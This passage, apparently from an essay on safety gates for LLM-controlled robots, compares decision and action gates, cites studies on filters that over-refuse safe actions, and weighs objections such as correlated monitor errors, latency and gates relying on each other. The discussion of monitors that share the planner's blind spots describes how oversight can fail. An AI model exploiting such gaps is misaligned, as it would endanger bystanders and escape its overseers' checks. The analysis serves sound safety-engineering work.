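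CORE and Brunke and colleagues' filter both turn a judgement about meaning into a region and enforce it, which covers steps 2 and 4 of the procedure. Neither tests conditional approval, because neither has a decision gate that rejects a plan after the filter signals that it can't keep a margin. No experiment yet seems to have compared coordinated and independent gates on the same robot.

Later studies measure how much motion a single strict check blocks. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a language model proposed movements and a second program checked whether the robots could carry them out safely. The check blocked motion in 60.2% of cycles. At a stairwell it approved no motion, which kept the robot away from a descending staircase. That was clearly right, but the 60.2% figure does not show how many of the other blocked movements would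 have done harm.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) directly counts the safe actions that filters refuse. The filters work on a compressed version of the camera image. Those that used the version the planner had learned for its own task refused many safe actions and kept the planner from reaching most of its goals. A filter that learned its own version from examples of safe and unsafe actions prevented most contacts and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter. However, this filter allowed more contacts with walls than the others, and the study covers only one simulated environment.

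A test of coordinated gates could use the same measures. It would have to count accidents, completed tasks and refused safe plans. The robots with and without coordination would also need the same sensors and the same margin around each danger. Otherwise, the coordinated robot might finish more tasks simply because its margins were smaller.

The decision gate may also work better if it can accept part of an instruction and reject the rest. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. The software described in the paper refuses the second part and carries out the first. On 97 long instructions that mixed safe and unsafe parts, it completed the safe part in 83.51% of cases and carried out none of the harmful requests. It checks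 only plans, so a robot would still need an action gate to check its movements.

### Objections to the two gates

Developers could instead train the model to behave safely. Kim and colleagues agree that this improves typical behaviour, but training alone leaves nothing to stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. Training data also contains few serious accidents, which are the situations that matter most. Training and gates work well together, since the gates have fewer plans to reject if the model seldom proposes dangerous ones. But as with shielded learning agents, a model that trains behind a gate may come to depend on it.

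The gates may also share the model's mistakes, which is a harder problem. Suppose the planner writes a dangerous plan in 1 of 100 tasks, and a second language model misses 5% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in 2,000 tasks. If both learned from similar data and the second model misses half of the planner's dangerous plans, one gets through every 200 tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for ways to measure how strongly the errors are linked. Separate sensors help, but Tsai and colleagues point out that the planner, monitor and controller can each work as designed while all three rely on the same outdated picture of the room.

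The decision gate may also be too slow. CORE's vision-language model took 4.4 seconds on average to write its rules, placing them on the map took another 0.75 seconds, and the filter took only 0.04 seconds. The total is about 5.2 seconds, in which a child walking at 1 m/s covers more than 5 m. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate should make cautious adjustments until the decision gate has finished. The robot would then slow down whenever something unexpected happens, even if it turns out to be harmless. But the robot could do much of the slow reasoning earlier. When it picks up a hot pan, it can work out that the pan needs 1.0 m of clearance from people. It then only has to detect when a person comes in, which takes much less time.

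The last objection is that conditional approval could lead each gate to rely on the other, as Uber's software and its operator did in Tempe. The decision gate could let a risky plan through because the action gate is supposed to keep the distance, while the action gate is designed on the assumption that the plan is sensible. But Uber's software relied on the operator without checking that she was watching the road, whereas the decision gate approves a plan only after the action gate confirms a particular margin. This works only if the confirmation expires after a moment, because the child keeps moving, and if the decision gate treats a missing confirmation as a "no".

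Both gates still depend on the monitoring layer for the margin. If that layer mistakes the hot pan for a cold one, the action gate correctly reports that the robot can keep 0.3 m away, the decision gate approves, and the robot carries the pan past the child at that distance. An engineer could guard against this by having the robot treat every pan off the stove as hot, but it would then take detours with cold pans too.
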